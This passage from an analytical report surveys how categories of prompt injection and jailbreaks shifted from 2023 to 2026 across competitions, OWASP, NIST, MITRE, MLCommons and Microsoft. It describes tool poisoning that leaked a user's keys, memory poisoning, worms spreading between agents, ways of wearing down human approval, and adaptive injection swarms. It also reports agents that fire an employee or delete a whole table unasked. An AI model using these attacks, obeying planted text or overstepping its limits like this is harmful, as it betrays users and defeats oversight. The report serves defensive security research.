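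Every attack in the competition was indirect by design, so the list classifies attacks by how they were constructed and not by how they were delivered. Even with delivery fixed, the most successful strategies varied by type of agent, and only one ranked in the top three for every type.

A template that presented the whole interaction as a simulation worked especially widely, succeeding in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes, though a single participant submitted all 63 versions of it. It closely resembles the older "pretending" prompts that dominated JailbreakChat.

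These figures describe models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. When the attacks were rerun, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the original competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro because 344 of the attacks came from people who had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least 37% of the other attacks must have succeeded to bring the total to 45%, so most of the improvement looks real. Attackers who designed new injections for Gemini 3 Pro would probably succeed more than 16% of the time.

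Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a finished product. Its results will not be directly comparable with the earlier rates, because participants attack the product instead of the model alone.

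### Does an injection count as a jailbreak?

Writers disagree about what to call these attacks. Some use "jailbreak" for almost any successful attack on a model. The 2025 ICML tutorial, for example, included attacks that make agents violate privacy. Others use "prompt injection" as the broader term. Reddy and Gujral list the DAN role-play as an example of prompt injection, and Google describes a user jailbreaking a chatbot as a direct injection. Willison treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as distinct, while Damianakis and Psounis define them separately but allow them to overlap.

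Khodayari and colleagues use "jailbreak" in yet another sense, to mean a technique within an injection that uses language to try to suspend the model's existing constraints. They gave this label to 2,499 of the 4,093 injections that protect personal information or copyright. A website owner who asks an AI not to reuse a biography can therefore count as using a jailbreak, even though the owner isn't seeking forbidden content.

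These choices determine whether indirect injection looks like a new category:

| Use of the terms | DAN | EchoLeak | Effect of indirect injection on a jailbreak taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jailbreak" covers most attacks | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Adds a category |
| "Prompt injection" includes jailbreaks | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Splits an existing category by delivery |
| Separate definitions that can overlap | Jailbreak, and also an injection if it overrides an application's instructions | Injection only | Adds a delivery route for planted text that seeks forbidden content, but no new goal |
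| "Jailbreak" is a technique | A technique label | Injection, with or without the label | Adds nothing |

Anyone counting new categories has to use the same definition of a jailbreak for both the old taxonomy and the new one. A narrow definition for 2023 and a broad one for 2026 would make every injection look like a new kind of jailbreak, including those that Perez and Ribeiro described before ChatGPT was released.

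The third row, which defines a jailbreak by its goal, is still the most useful for tracing how the term's meaning has drifted. The two kinds of attacker can still use similar tools. Willison notes that Google adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a 2023 method for finding jailbreaks, to search for injections.

People who agree that EchoLeak was an injection disagree about how finely to classify it. Willison calls it an extended variant of a known attack. INCIBE's record lists it under command injection, an old category of software flaw, while the GCVE vulnerability database (2025) uses a more general injection class. Ravia accepts the term "indirect prompt injection" but proposes a narrower category, "LLM Scope Violation", for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent.

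Ravia argues that the extra category could help developers build defences. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, but naming stack overflows as a particular type helped them develop a defence against those. Similarly, a defence against scope violations could check whether an outsider's email was triggering access to internal files, however innocent its wording. If that check stops attacks that a general injection filter misses, the narrower category is worth having, even though the underlying attack is not new.

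## Which categories appeared once models could use tools and keep memory?

Agents that call tools, save notes and pass work to one another give an attacker more places to put text than a chatbot does. The attacker also has more to gain, because the model's output can change things outside the conversation.

| What an agent adds | How an attacker can use it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Hide instructions in the text that explains a tool | Tool poisoning |
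| Tool outputs | Plant instructions in what a tool returns | Indirect injection |
| Stored memory | Make the agent save an instruction for later | Memory poisoning |
| Other agents | Have one agent pass instructions to another | Attacks between agents |
| Power to act | Turn any of these into a payment, a deletion or a leak | Task hijacking |

Indirect injection was already familiar by 2023. The others spread as products gained the features they depend on.

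### Poisoned tool descriptions

An agent needs information about what its tools do to choose one. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, each server offers a set of tools, each with a description in ordinary language that the application puts into the model's context.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) described how an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description, and named the attack tool poisoning. The model receives the whole description, while the user usually sees a simplified version. The researchers tried the attack on Cursor, a coding agent, with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The agent read private login keys from the user's computer and sent them to the attacker's server as an extra input to the tool. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog box didn't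 show the keys.

A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. In shadowing, another variant, a malicious server's description contains instructions for how the model should use a different server's tool. An agent connected to both servers sent all its emails to the attacker, even though the user had named another recipient. The malicious tool never had to run, so the user would see only a trusted tool running.

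These were demonstrations by a company that sells security tools for agents, and the company reported no success rates. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that tool poisoning has since become an active threat, and counts 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. That total covers flaws of every kind, so it doesn't measure how common poisoned descriptions are.

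Invariant Labs considers tool poisoning a specialized form of indirect injection. Willison connects it to the "confused deputy", an older software problem in which a program uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who has none. Listing tool poisoning separately is still useful in practice. According to Damianakis and Psounis, AI companies generally give high authority to tool definitions written by an application's developer, but no more authority to MCP descriptions than to a web page. The definitions and descriptions look much alike in the model's context, and a defence that screens only documents and tool results would miss both.

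### Memory that outlasts the attack

Memory poisoning takes two steps. The attacker first puts an instruction in something the agent reads, and the agent saves it to memory. In a later session, the agent loads the instruction and follows it, although nothing from the attacker appears in that session's messages.

In the 2025 Microsoft paper *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues tested a memory attack on an email assistant that ran on GPT-4o and chose what to store in memory. One email described a fake new office procedure that required forwarding messages about the company's code to an outside address. The researchers then sent ten ordinary emails about code, and the assistant leaked four of them. In the other six cases, it hadn't checked its memory before replying. When they changed the system prompt to encourage it to check, the attack's success rate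 rose above 80%.

The test used only ten emails, but the reason for the increase is clear enough. A change that would normally make the assistant more useful also made the attack more reliable. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways planted text can persist. It can sit in an email or document until a relevant question causes the application to retrieve it, or it can enter a long-term memory that the application loads into every conversation. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the second, stronger form on ChatGPT in September 2024, using a web page to plant a memory that kept leaking data. A month later, another demonstration planted a memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from a page the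 attacker controlled, so the attacker could change the goal long after the original injection.

Attacks that span sessions are hard to classify with a taxonomy designed for single conversations, because the session containing the attack may show no harm, and the harm occurs in a later session when the attacker is absent.

### Messages between agents

An agent's output can become another agent's input, so a single injection could compromise many agents. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spread between email assistants. An incoming email made the assistant copy the attacker's text into its outgoing mail, where the recipient's assistant could pick it up and do the same. Prompt Infection, demonstrated in October 2024, spread instructions among agents working together in one system.

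Bryan and colleagues also describe how an attacker might add an agent with the same name as a system's security agent, so that the impostor receives work meant for the real one. If a group of agents decides by consensus, the attacker might add ten that always vote the same way.

Their "multi-agent jailbreak" is the most relevant to older taxonomies. The attacker works out how the agents transform one another's messages, then submits a prompt that leads the next-to-last agent to write out a known jailbreak and pass it to the last. A filter that checks the user's input for known jailbreaks would miss it, because the jailbreak doesn't appear until later. The scenario comes from an analysis of possible failures and has no measured success rate, but it shows how a known jailbreak could reach a model through another agent instead of directly from the user.

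### How the measured harm moved from text to action

Wei and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer. Tests of agents need a different standard, and they use at least two.

| What the test measures | Attacker | Success | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | The user | The model answers a forbidden request | Most jailbreak tests from 2023 |
| Harmful completed task | The user | The agent uses its tools to carry out a harmful task | AgentHarm |
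| Hijacked user task | A third party | The agent takes the attacker's action while working for an innocent user | AgentDojo, InjecAgent |

AgentHarm is the closest to a traditional jailbreak test, since Dziemian and colleagues describe it as a test of direct misuse. But for an attack to succeed, the agent must complete the task as well as agree to it.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent test indirect injection by placing instructions in a tool's output and checking whether the agent follows them. InjecAgent also groups attacks by type of harm. Agent Security Bench includes indirect injection in a wider comparison of attacks and defences across tool-using agents.

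The action in a hijacked task may be ordinary. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues designed, the agent marks an email as read, which hides an important deadline from the user. The harm depends on whose email it is and who wanted it hidden, so a list of forbidden requests is little help in identifying such attacks.

Scoring changed as well. Schulhoff and colleagues used a printed phrase as a stand-in for a malicious tool call, but newer tests check the call itself. Of the 41 scenarios in the 2026 competition, 39 used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and 32 of those also had a language model judge the agent's final reply. The remaining two scenarios relied on the reply alone.

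### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier public competition, which ran on Gray Swan's platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. Each model worked as an agent with simulated tools and a policy to follow. For example, one shopping assistant had information that its user was 14 and had to refuse to buy a gun. Participants could type their attacks as the user or plant them in outside data. Automated judges scored the results, and human experts handled appeals.

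Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The paper calculates its success rates from user sessions rather than individual attempts, which gives higher figures.

| Policy violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | None |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
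| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Prohibited actions were the hardest violation to cause by typing to the agent and the easiest to cause through planted text. A taxonomy that recorded only the attacker's goal would combine both routes into a single rate of 15.9% and hide this difference. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because participants chose which attacks to try and where.

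Every model broke its policy at least once for every type of behaviour tested. The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models violated 20% to 60% of the policies with one attempt per behaviour, and most came close to 100% with ten attempts. Common strategies included imitating a system message, faking the model's own reasoning and pretending that a new session had begun.

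The success rates of 3.4% from 2025 and 3.2% from the 2026 competition are not directly comparable, so their similarity does not mean that nothing had improved. The later competition allowed only indirect attacks, usually required the agent to hide what it had done, and used newer models. Its participants could also test an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submissions, the 2026 success rate was 12.8%.

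### Where current models stand

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo and InjecAgent now mostly fail against leading models. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These results don't mean the problem is solved, because in late 2025 researchers bypassed twelve defences by adapting their attacks to each one, which raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

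The Google DeepMind team built a harder test with 100 scenarios. In one, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the planted text tells the agent to record someone's blood pressure. The unwanted action is deliberately harmless. A model that mistakes the planted text for a real instruction might still reject a harmful action because it recognizes the harm, and the researchers wanted to measure only the mistake.

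The attacker was a group of AI agents that revised the text after each failure, making up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked when Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack.

| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
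| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

When three weaker Gemini models ran the attack instead, none of them succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. So a model that appears completely secure when tested with last year's attacker models may still fail against newer ones.

The researchers switched off Google's separate filters and didn't test models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The attacks also had harmless goals, which probably made them easier than attempted theft. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with the filters on and only 25 attempts allowed, a version of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six. All of these figures concern planted instructions, whereas AgentHarm tests how often agents carry out harmful tasks for their own users.

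### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" has become too broad a label for attacks that now resemble malware. They propose the term promptware, and divide an attack into seven stages adapted from the "kill chain" that security teams use to describe intrusions:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past a restriction, which they call jailbreaking.
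3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model look for useful data and tools.
4. Persistence: the text survives in stored data or memory.
5. Command and control: the compromised application fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the application does the harm, such as stealing data or running malicious code.

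An attack can skip or combine stages, although command and control requires persistence. The unit of analysis is now a whole campaign, so jailbreaking and injection are steps in one attack rather than competing labels for it.

Their use of "jailbreaking" covers getting past an application's controls as well as a model's safety training. They count EchoLeak as having a jailbreaking stage because Copilot automatically mixed an outsider's email with internal files, even though the attack sought nothing that safety training forbids.

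They mapped 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. No attack reached more than five stages.

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

Later attacks span more stages, but most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on three cases. After 2024, the share of attacks with at least four stages rose from 7 of 12 to 15 of 21. Those two counts add up to 22 attacks, one more than the number in the paper's abstract.

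The labels are debatable. A planted email counts as persistent because it waits in the mailbox until the assistant retrieves it. The poisoned web pages of 2023 also waited for a model to retrieve them, but they are not counted as persistent. Counting them would narrow the gap between the periods.

A more serious objection is that the list reflects what researchers chose to investigate and publish. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, not a random sample. Rehberger alone accounts for 12 of the 36. Nassi, one of the paper's authors, co-wrote the studies behind three of the nine five-stage attacks, including two of the three from 2024. Eight of the 21 most recent cases date from August 2025, which probably reflects the timing of publication more than the timing of criminal attacks. A simple injection that would have made news in 2023 may no longer seem worth writing up, and that alone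 could make the average chain longer.

New features clearly made new attack stages available. Nobody could poison ChatGPT's long-term memory before it had one, and an assistant that can't send messages can't spread a worm by email. The list is good evidence of what is possible, but its 36 selected cases can't show how often real attackers use these stages.

Some attacks on agents also fall outside the kill chain because they don't depend on the attacker's words. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's email. Safety training gave Claude no reason to refuse, because the task was legitimate and the attack involved no planted instruction.

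### Attacks and faults in Microsoft's taxonomy

The taxonomy by Bryan and colleagues lists 27 ways agents can fail. It sorts them by whether they existed before agents and whether they threaten security or safety. It does not separate attacks from accidents, but readers can do so using the descriptions and examples.

| Type of entry | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 12 | Memory poisoning, agent impersonation, multi-agent jailbreaks |
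| Design weakness that an attacker exploits | 2 | Incorrect permissions, insufficient isolation |
| Fault that needs no attacker | 13 | Hallucinations, excessive agency, misinterpretation of instructions |

All 11 safety entries are faults that need no attacker, and so are two of the 16 security entries. In one example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee. In another, a user says "get rid of it" about a single record, and the agent deletes the whole table. An attacker might want the same results, so counting harmful outcomes would mix attacks with faults. Comparing all 27 entries with the ten jailbreak patterns of 2023 would count the 13 faults as attacks, and they would account for much of the apparent growth.

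Microsoft's April 2025 taxonomy classes six security failures as new, all of them in systems with several agents. It lists indirect injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools among the existing problems that agents make worse. So Microsoft's testers thought at the time that tools and memory had mostly made known attacks more serious.

Microsoft added seven categories in June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents:

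- compromise of the plugins, tools and templates that an agent relies on;
- goal hijacking;
- agents that claim false permissions from other agents;
- instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen;
- early input that biases the later steps of a long session;
- abuse of MCP and similar plugin systems;
- disclosure of an agent's tools and internal design.

The reasons for the revision strongly support the view that taxonomies change when systems do. Since the first version, MCP had become a standard, and agents that operate a computer through its screen had gone from research into products. The testing also changed which older categories looked important. The testers succeeded most consistently at getting past the point where a person has to approve an action, either by wearing the person down with requests or by using a series of steps that each seemed too minor to question. They often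 combined indirect injection with memory poisoning. Microsoft gives no counts for these findings, and its testers were professionals looking for weaknesses.

Two of the seven additions share a name or subject with categories that Perez and Ribeiro described in 2022. They used "goal hijacking" to mean making an application print a chosen phrase, whereas Microsoft uses it to mean quietly redirecting an agent's goal. Perez and Ribeiro's other category, prompt leaking, now falls under the disclosure of an agent's design. A leaked chatbot prompt mostly embarrasses the chatbot's owner, but a leaked agent prompt can reveal which tools the agent has and when it asks for approval, which an attacker can use to plan the next step.

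## How did standards bodies and AI developers revise their categories?

Microsoft's two versions are easier to compare than two taxonomies from different teams, because the author and purpose stayed roughly the same. Several other organizations have revised their lists since 2023.

### Three editions of the OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of ten security risks. It released its first list for applications built on language models on 1 August 2023. The second edition is titled "2025" but came out on 18 November 2024, according to its revision history (OWASP, 2024). OWASP (2026) released the third edition on 3 August 2026.

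Prompt injection has been first on all three lists. OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM01*, already separated direct from indirect injection. In one of its scenarios, a web page makes a plugin (an early kind of tool) delete the user's emails. The same list had headings for insecure plugin design and for excessive agency, which covers the risks of letting a model act on other systems. Most academic taxonomies of the time classified prompts, whereas OWASP classified risks to a whole application, including its plugins and the documents it reads.

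OWASP also changed its definition of "jailbreaking". In 2023 the word was another name for direct injection, in which a user overwrites or reveals the system prompt. Under that definition, a DAN role-play sent to a model with no system prompt would not be a jailbreak. OWASP's later wording, quoted in FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025), defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols. The change split one category into two, although no new attack was involved.

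The second edition's entry also warned about instructions hidden in images that accompany harmless text. That edition already mentioned "cross-modal attacks", although Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a software vendor's summary, describes attacks through images and audio as an addition of 2026. The treatment of agents seems to have changed more. The 2026 entry has the same heading but covers injections that persist in memory and manipulated outputs that become real actions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) also describes these as an expansion of the entry's scope.

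The other headings moved more. The table gives each risk's rank. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports the 2026 order.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Poisoning of training data, later of data and models | 3 | 4 | 5 |
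| Denial of service, later "unbounded consumption" | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Overreliance, later "misinformation" | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| System prompt leakage, later "hidden context exposure" | None | 7 | 8 |
| Weaknesses in the stores an application retrieves documents from | None | 8 | 9 |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | None | None |
| Model theft | 10 | None | None |

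"Hidden context exposure" is the only new heading in 2026 and system prompt leakage is the only one missing, so the new heading looks like a broader name for the same category.

### Votes, incidents and a second list

Until 2026, OWASP ranked these risks by expert judgement. For the third edition it also analyzed thousands of real incidents, although a community vote still largely determined the order. The incident data and the vote differed most strikingly on prompt injection. Respan reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incident counts alone, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* also notes how few cases were on record.

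Injections may be more common than a low count suggests. An incident report may record what went wrong but not how the attacker got in, so a theft like the one EchoLeak made possible could easily be classified as a disclosure of sensitive information. Successful defences would also keep the count low. Even so, injection's first place on the list is better evidence of practitioners' fears than of the incidents they usually face.

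Excessive agency has stronger support. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which the experts and the incident data agree most clearly. It has risen from eighth place to third over the three editions.

In December 2025, between the second and third editions of its original list, OWASP published a separate top ten for agentic applications. In the 2026 announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the original list, argued that AI is moving from models that generate content to agents that act, and that security teams should assume a model will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can access, decide and do. This is probably why OWASP made a separate list. Such limits mostly concern permissions and identities, which need more detailed guidance than a single entry on excessive agency can give. Adding more entries for them to the original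 list would have meant dropping several other risks to keep it at ten.

The original list still covers agents, however. Its prompt injection entry now includes memory and harmful actions, and OWASP maps the list's categories to those on the agentic list. Adding the two lists together would therefore count some risks twice and exaggerate the number of new ones.

### NIST and MITRE

NIST published editions of AI 100-2, its report on attacks against AI, in January 2024 and March 2025. The 2025 edition renamed attacks typed by the user from "direct prompt injection" to "direct prompting attacks", changed one of the attacker's objectives from "abuse" to "misuse", and added a section on the security of agents. According to that section, agents are exposed to the same prompt attacks as other systems and carry additional risks because they can act.

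The first of these changes removed the word "injection" from the name of the category that contains jailbreaks. Four months earlier, OWASP had made jailbreaking a form of injection. The two bodies had looked at much the same attacks and revised their terms in opposite directions, so their choice of words is weak evidence of how the attacks were changing.

MITRE, a non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE updates ATLAS in small releases, so it gives a better idea of when agents became a concern. In March 2025, ATLAS gained eight techniques and four sub-techniques for attacks on generative AI, according to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*. A later update focused on agents and added 14 techniques and sub-techniques by Zenity's count, including poisoning the context that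 an agent works from.

The October release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describe many of these agent techniques. An attacker might read an agent's configuration to find out which tools it has, take login credentials from it, or send stolen data out through a tool call. These steps happen once an attack is under way and require no new way of wording a prompt. MITRE also renamed an existing technique, "LLM Plugin Compromise", as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so ATLAS already had a category for attacks through tools before it had many terms for agents.

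The first ATLAS update of 2026 continued in this direction, with additions that included credential theft through agents' tools, data destruction, and "clickbait" attacks on agent-operated browsers, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *MITRE ATLAS and agentic AI security*. MITRE's practical exercises have changed more slowly than its catalogue. In May, MITRE (2026) described new software for rehearsing attacks on AI systems, and the initial scenarios included prompt injection against an organization's chatbot.

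MITRE and OWASP both have ties to Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. Zenity supplied MITRE's March 2025 techniques from its own catalogue and worked with MITRE on the 14 that followed. OWASP's announcement names Zenity's co-founder, Bargury, as a supporter of the 2026 list. Zenity's researchers may well be right about what matters, but because of these ties, the two bodies' decisions to give agents more space are weaker evidence than the same conclusion from two independent groups would be.

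### Why MLCommons kept to single messages

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, released its first jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. The following February, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) set out a taxonomy for later versions. The taxonomy covers only attacks that a user makes in a single message, although the multi-turn attack Crescendo had been public since 2024 and indirect injection since 2023.

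The researchers deliberately left out multi-turn manipulation and indirect injection because both are hard to measure. They call multi-turn manipulation an important real-world threat, but it depends on the state of the conversation and on how the attacker adapts, so individual attacks are hard to label and to test under controlled conditions. Indirect injection passes through several components, which can make it unclear where a piece of text came from. The researchers do not suggest that single-message attacks are more dangerous.

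The taxonomy is designed to make results from different years comparable, so each prompt must fit exactly one of its 17 lowest-level categories, and adding new categories must not require relabeling old prompts. The 17 categories belong to eight broader categories in four families.

| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning | Edits made by hand for one prompt; edits designed to work on many |
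| Encoding abuse | Changes how the text is represented | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers such as structured data formats |
| Overt carriers | Openly pushes the model to abandon its rules | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Arranges parts of the request to disguise the whole | Misleading context; assembly from fragments |

Nearly all of this would have been familiar in 2023. The main difference is the taxonomy's strict rule for placing each prompt, which sets aside prompts that combine several techniques when no single one dominates. Damianakis and Psounis found that prompt injections usually combine several techniques, and attempts in Gray Swan's 2026 competition typically did too. If jailbreaks are similar, the rule could exclude many realistic attacks.

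Maple and colleagues have a procedure for adding a branch when a new attack doesn't fit. They describe what is new about the attack, look for others that use the same trick, and keep the branch only if it still describes a way of manipulating one prompt. Multi-turn escalation could never meet that condition, however common it became. Their literature search also rejected any attack that required several turns. JailbreakChat had similarly filtered out conversations in 2023, but MLCommons excluded multi-turn attacks deliberately and said so.

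Their criticism of OWASP and NIST helps explain the choice. Both sort attacks partly by the resulting harm, so an encoded request and a role-play can fall under the same risk. That helps a company decide what to protect, but a tester also needs to know which technique got through. A list of risks also has to change when products gain new capabilities, whereas a benchmark loses much of its value if its categories change every year.

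*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reported the first full set of results, with the taxonomy unchanged. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests to each of eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then altered by jailbreaks from all eight categories. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

Role-play and templates had the highest rate of unsafe responses, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers at 32.8%. Rates for direct overrides, encoding tricks and both kinds of perturbation ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. Role-play had dominated the jailbreaks people shared in 2023, and its continued effectiveness is a good argument for keeping the category. But the results cover only 11 attacks, so a category's rate may depend on one or two of them. They also exclude the only misleading-context attack, because the automated judge could not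 assess it properly.

Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For the three smallest, the rate of unsafe responses rose by about 21 percentage points under attack. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered text.

The judge was not very accurate either. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The 37.9% rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would have flagged more than a third of all responses, and it flagged fewer than a fifth. The responses that people labelled were probably harder to judge than most. The ranking of categories is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages, as long as the judge's errors were not concentrated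 in particular categories.

MLCommons has been slow to widen the benchmark. After the first version, it planned to support more languages and kinds of input in version 1.0, but that version tested only text. In February, MLCommons (2026) listed tests that combine text with images among its next priorities, but did not list tests of conversations or agents, although the February paper discusses extending the work beyond single-turn attacks. The plans for version 1.1 focus on a better judge, more human labels and more attacks from the existing categories.

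### What was added and what was dropped

AI developers have revised their own lists in similar ways, so the table includes Microsoft's and OpenAI's changes alongside those of the standards bodies.

| Kind of change | Organization | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | OWASP, 2024 | System prompt leakage; weaknesses in document stores |
| Addition | NIST, 2025 | A section on the security of agents |
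| Addition | MITRE, 2025 | 12 techniques and sub-techniques for generative AI, then 14 for agents |
| Addition | Microsoft, 2026 | Seven categories of agent failure |
| Removal | OWASP, 2024 | Insecure plugin design and model theft lost their headings |
| Renaming | OWASP, 2024 | "Overreliance" became "misinformation" |
| Renaming | NIST, 2025 | "Direct prompt injection" became "direct prompting attacks" |
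| Renaming | MITRE, 2025 | "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" |
| Renaming | OpenAI, by 2025 | The lowest level in its ranking of instructions went from "Tool" to "Untrusted Text", then "No Authority" |
| Split | OWASP, by 2025 | Jailbreaking became one form of prompt injection instead of another name for the direct kind |
| Split | OWASP, 2025 | Agentic applications got their own list |
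| No change | MLCommons, 2026 | Version 1.0 kept the categories of version 0.7 |

The only removals in the table come from OWASP, which has to drop or merge something whenever it adds a risk to its list of ten. An attack can still work after OWASP removes its heading. OWASP dropped insecure plugin design in November 2024, just as agents were making plugins more important, so a company that stopped testing its plugins then would have stopped at a bad time. Less than a year later, MITRE had renamed its plugin technique to refer to agents' tools, and in June 2026 Microsoft added a category for the abuse of MCP and similar plugin systems.

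A catalogue without a fixed length, such as MITRE's, can keep growing without anyone deciding which old techniques still deserve attention. A longer catalogue therefore doesn't show that attackers have more methods that work. Finding that out requires running the old attacks against current models, as MLCommons did for single-message attacks.

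## Is there a stable set of attack methods beneath the changing categories?

A growing list of attacks can still describe the same few methods. A new category may reflect a new kind of system, or only a new name for an old method. It may also appear because developers patched their models against known attacks, which pushed attackers towards different ones, or because researchers looked in different places and found different attacks. These four explanations lead to different predictions.

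| What changed | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The systems | New categories follow new features, and attacks on an unchanged kind of system stay much the same | Attacks change although the system has no new features |
| The defences | Attackers move towards whatever current defences miss, even in an ordinary chat box | Attackers who face a defence use the same mix of methods as those who don't |
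| The sources of data | Collections from the same period differ depending on where researchers found the attacks | Different ways of collecting attacks produce the same mix |
| Only the labels and the delivery | One fixed list of constructions covers both old and new attacks | A new attack uses a construction that isn't on the list |

More than one of these can be true. For example, nobody could poison an agent's tool descriptions before agents had tools, but the text in a poisoned description may use a trick from 2022.

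### Six ways to build an attack

Damianakis and Psounis make the fullest case for a stable set of methods. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, published in October 2026, sorts prompt injections only by how they are constructed. To derive it, they held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. Their running example is an attacker who wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address.

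They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. The model decides what the text says, where it came from, whether it outranks earlier instructions, whether there is a reason to comply, what the situation is, and what format to reply in. This is a simplified account of behaviour, and they don't claim that a network contains six separate steps. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and the taxonomy has one class for each part.

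| Class | What the attacker changes | In the meeting-notes example | A defence that targets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Sending the notes appears as one more step in the user's task | Training the model to rank instructions by source |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The text looks like a notice from the system | Marking outside text so that the model can tell it apart |
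| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to inspect | The request is in code | Decoding text before checking it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The email says that a manager has approved | Verifying authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The situation | The email says that the assistant is in a simulation | Limiting the personas a model will adopt |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | The email demands a fixed reply with no room for a refusal | Checking the model's output |

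The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and Damianakis and Psounis expect those lower levels to grow. They make it much harder to add a class. A candidate must meet four conditions:

- It works by changing a part of the text that no existing class covers.
- It would not fit as a technique within an existing class.
- It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
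- It has its own kind of defence, different from those for the other classes.

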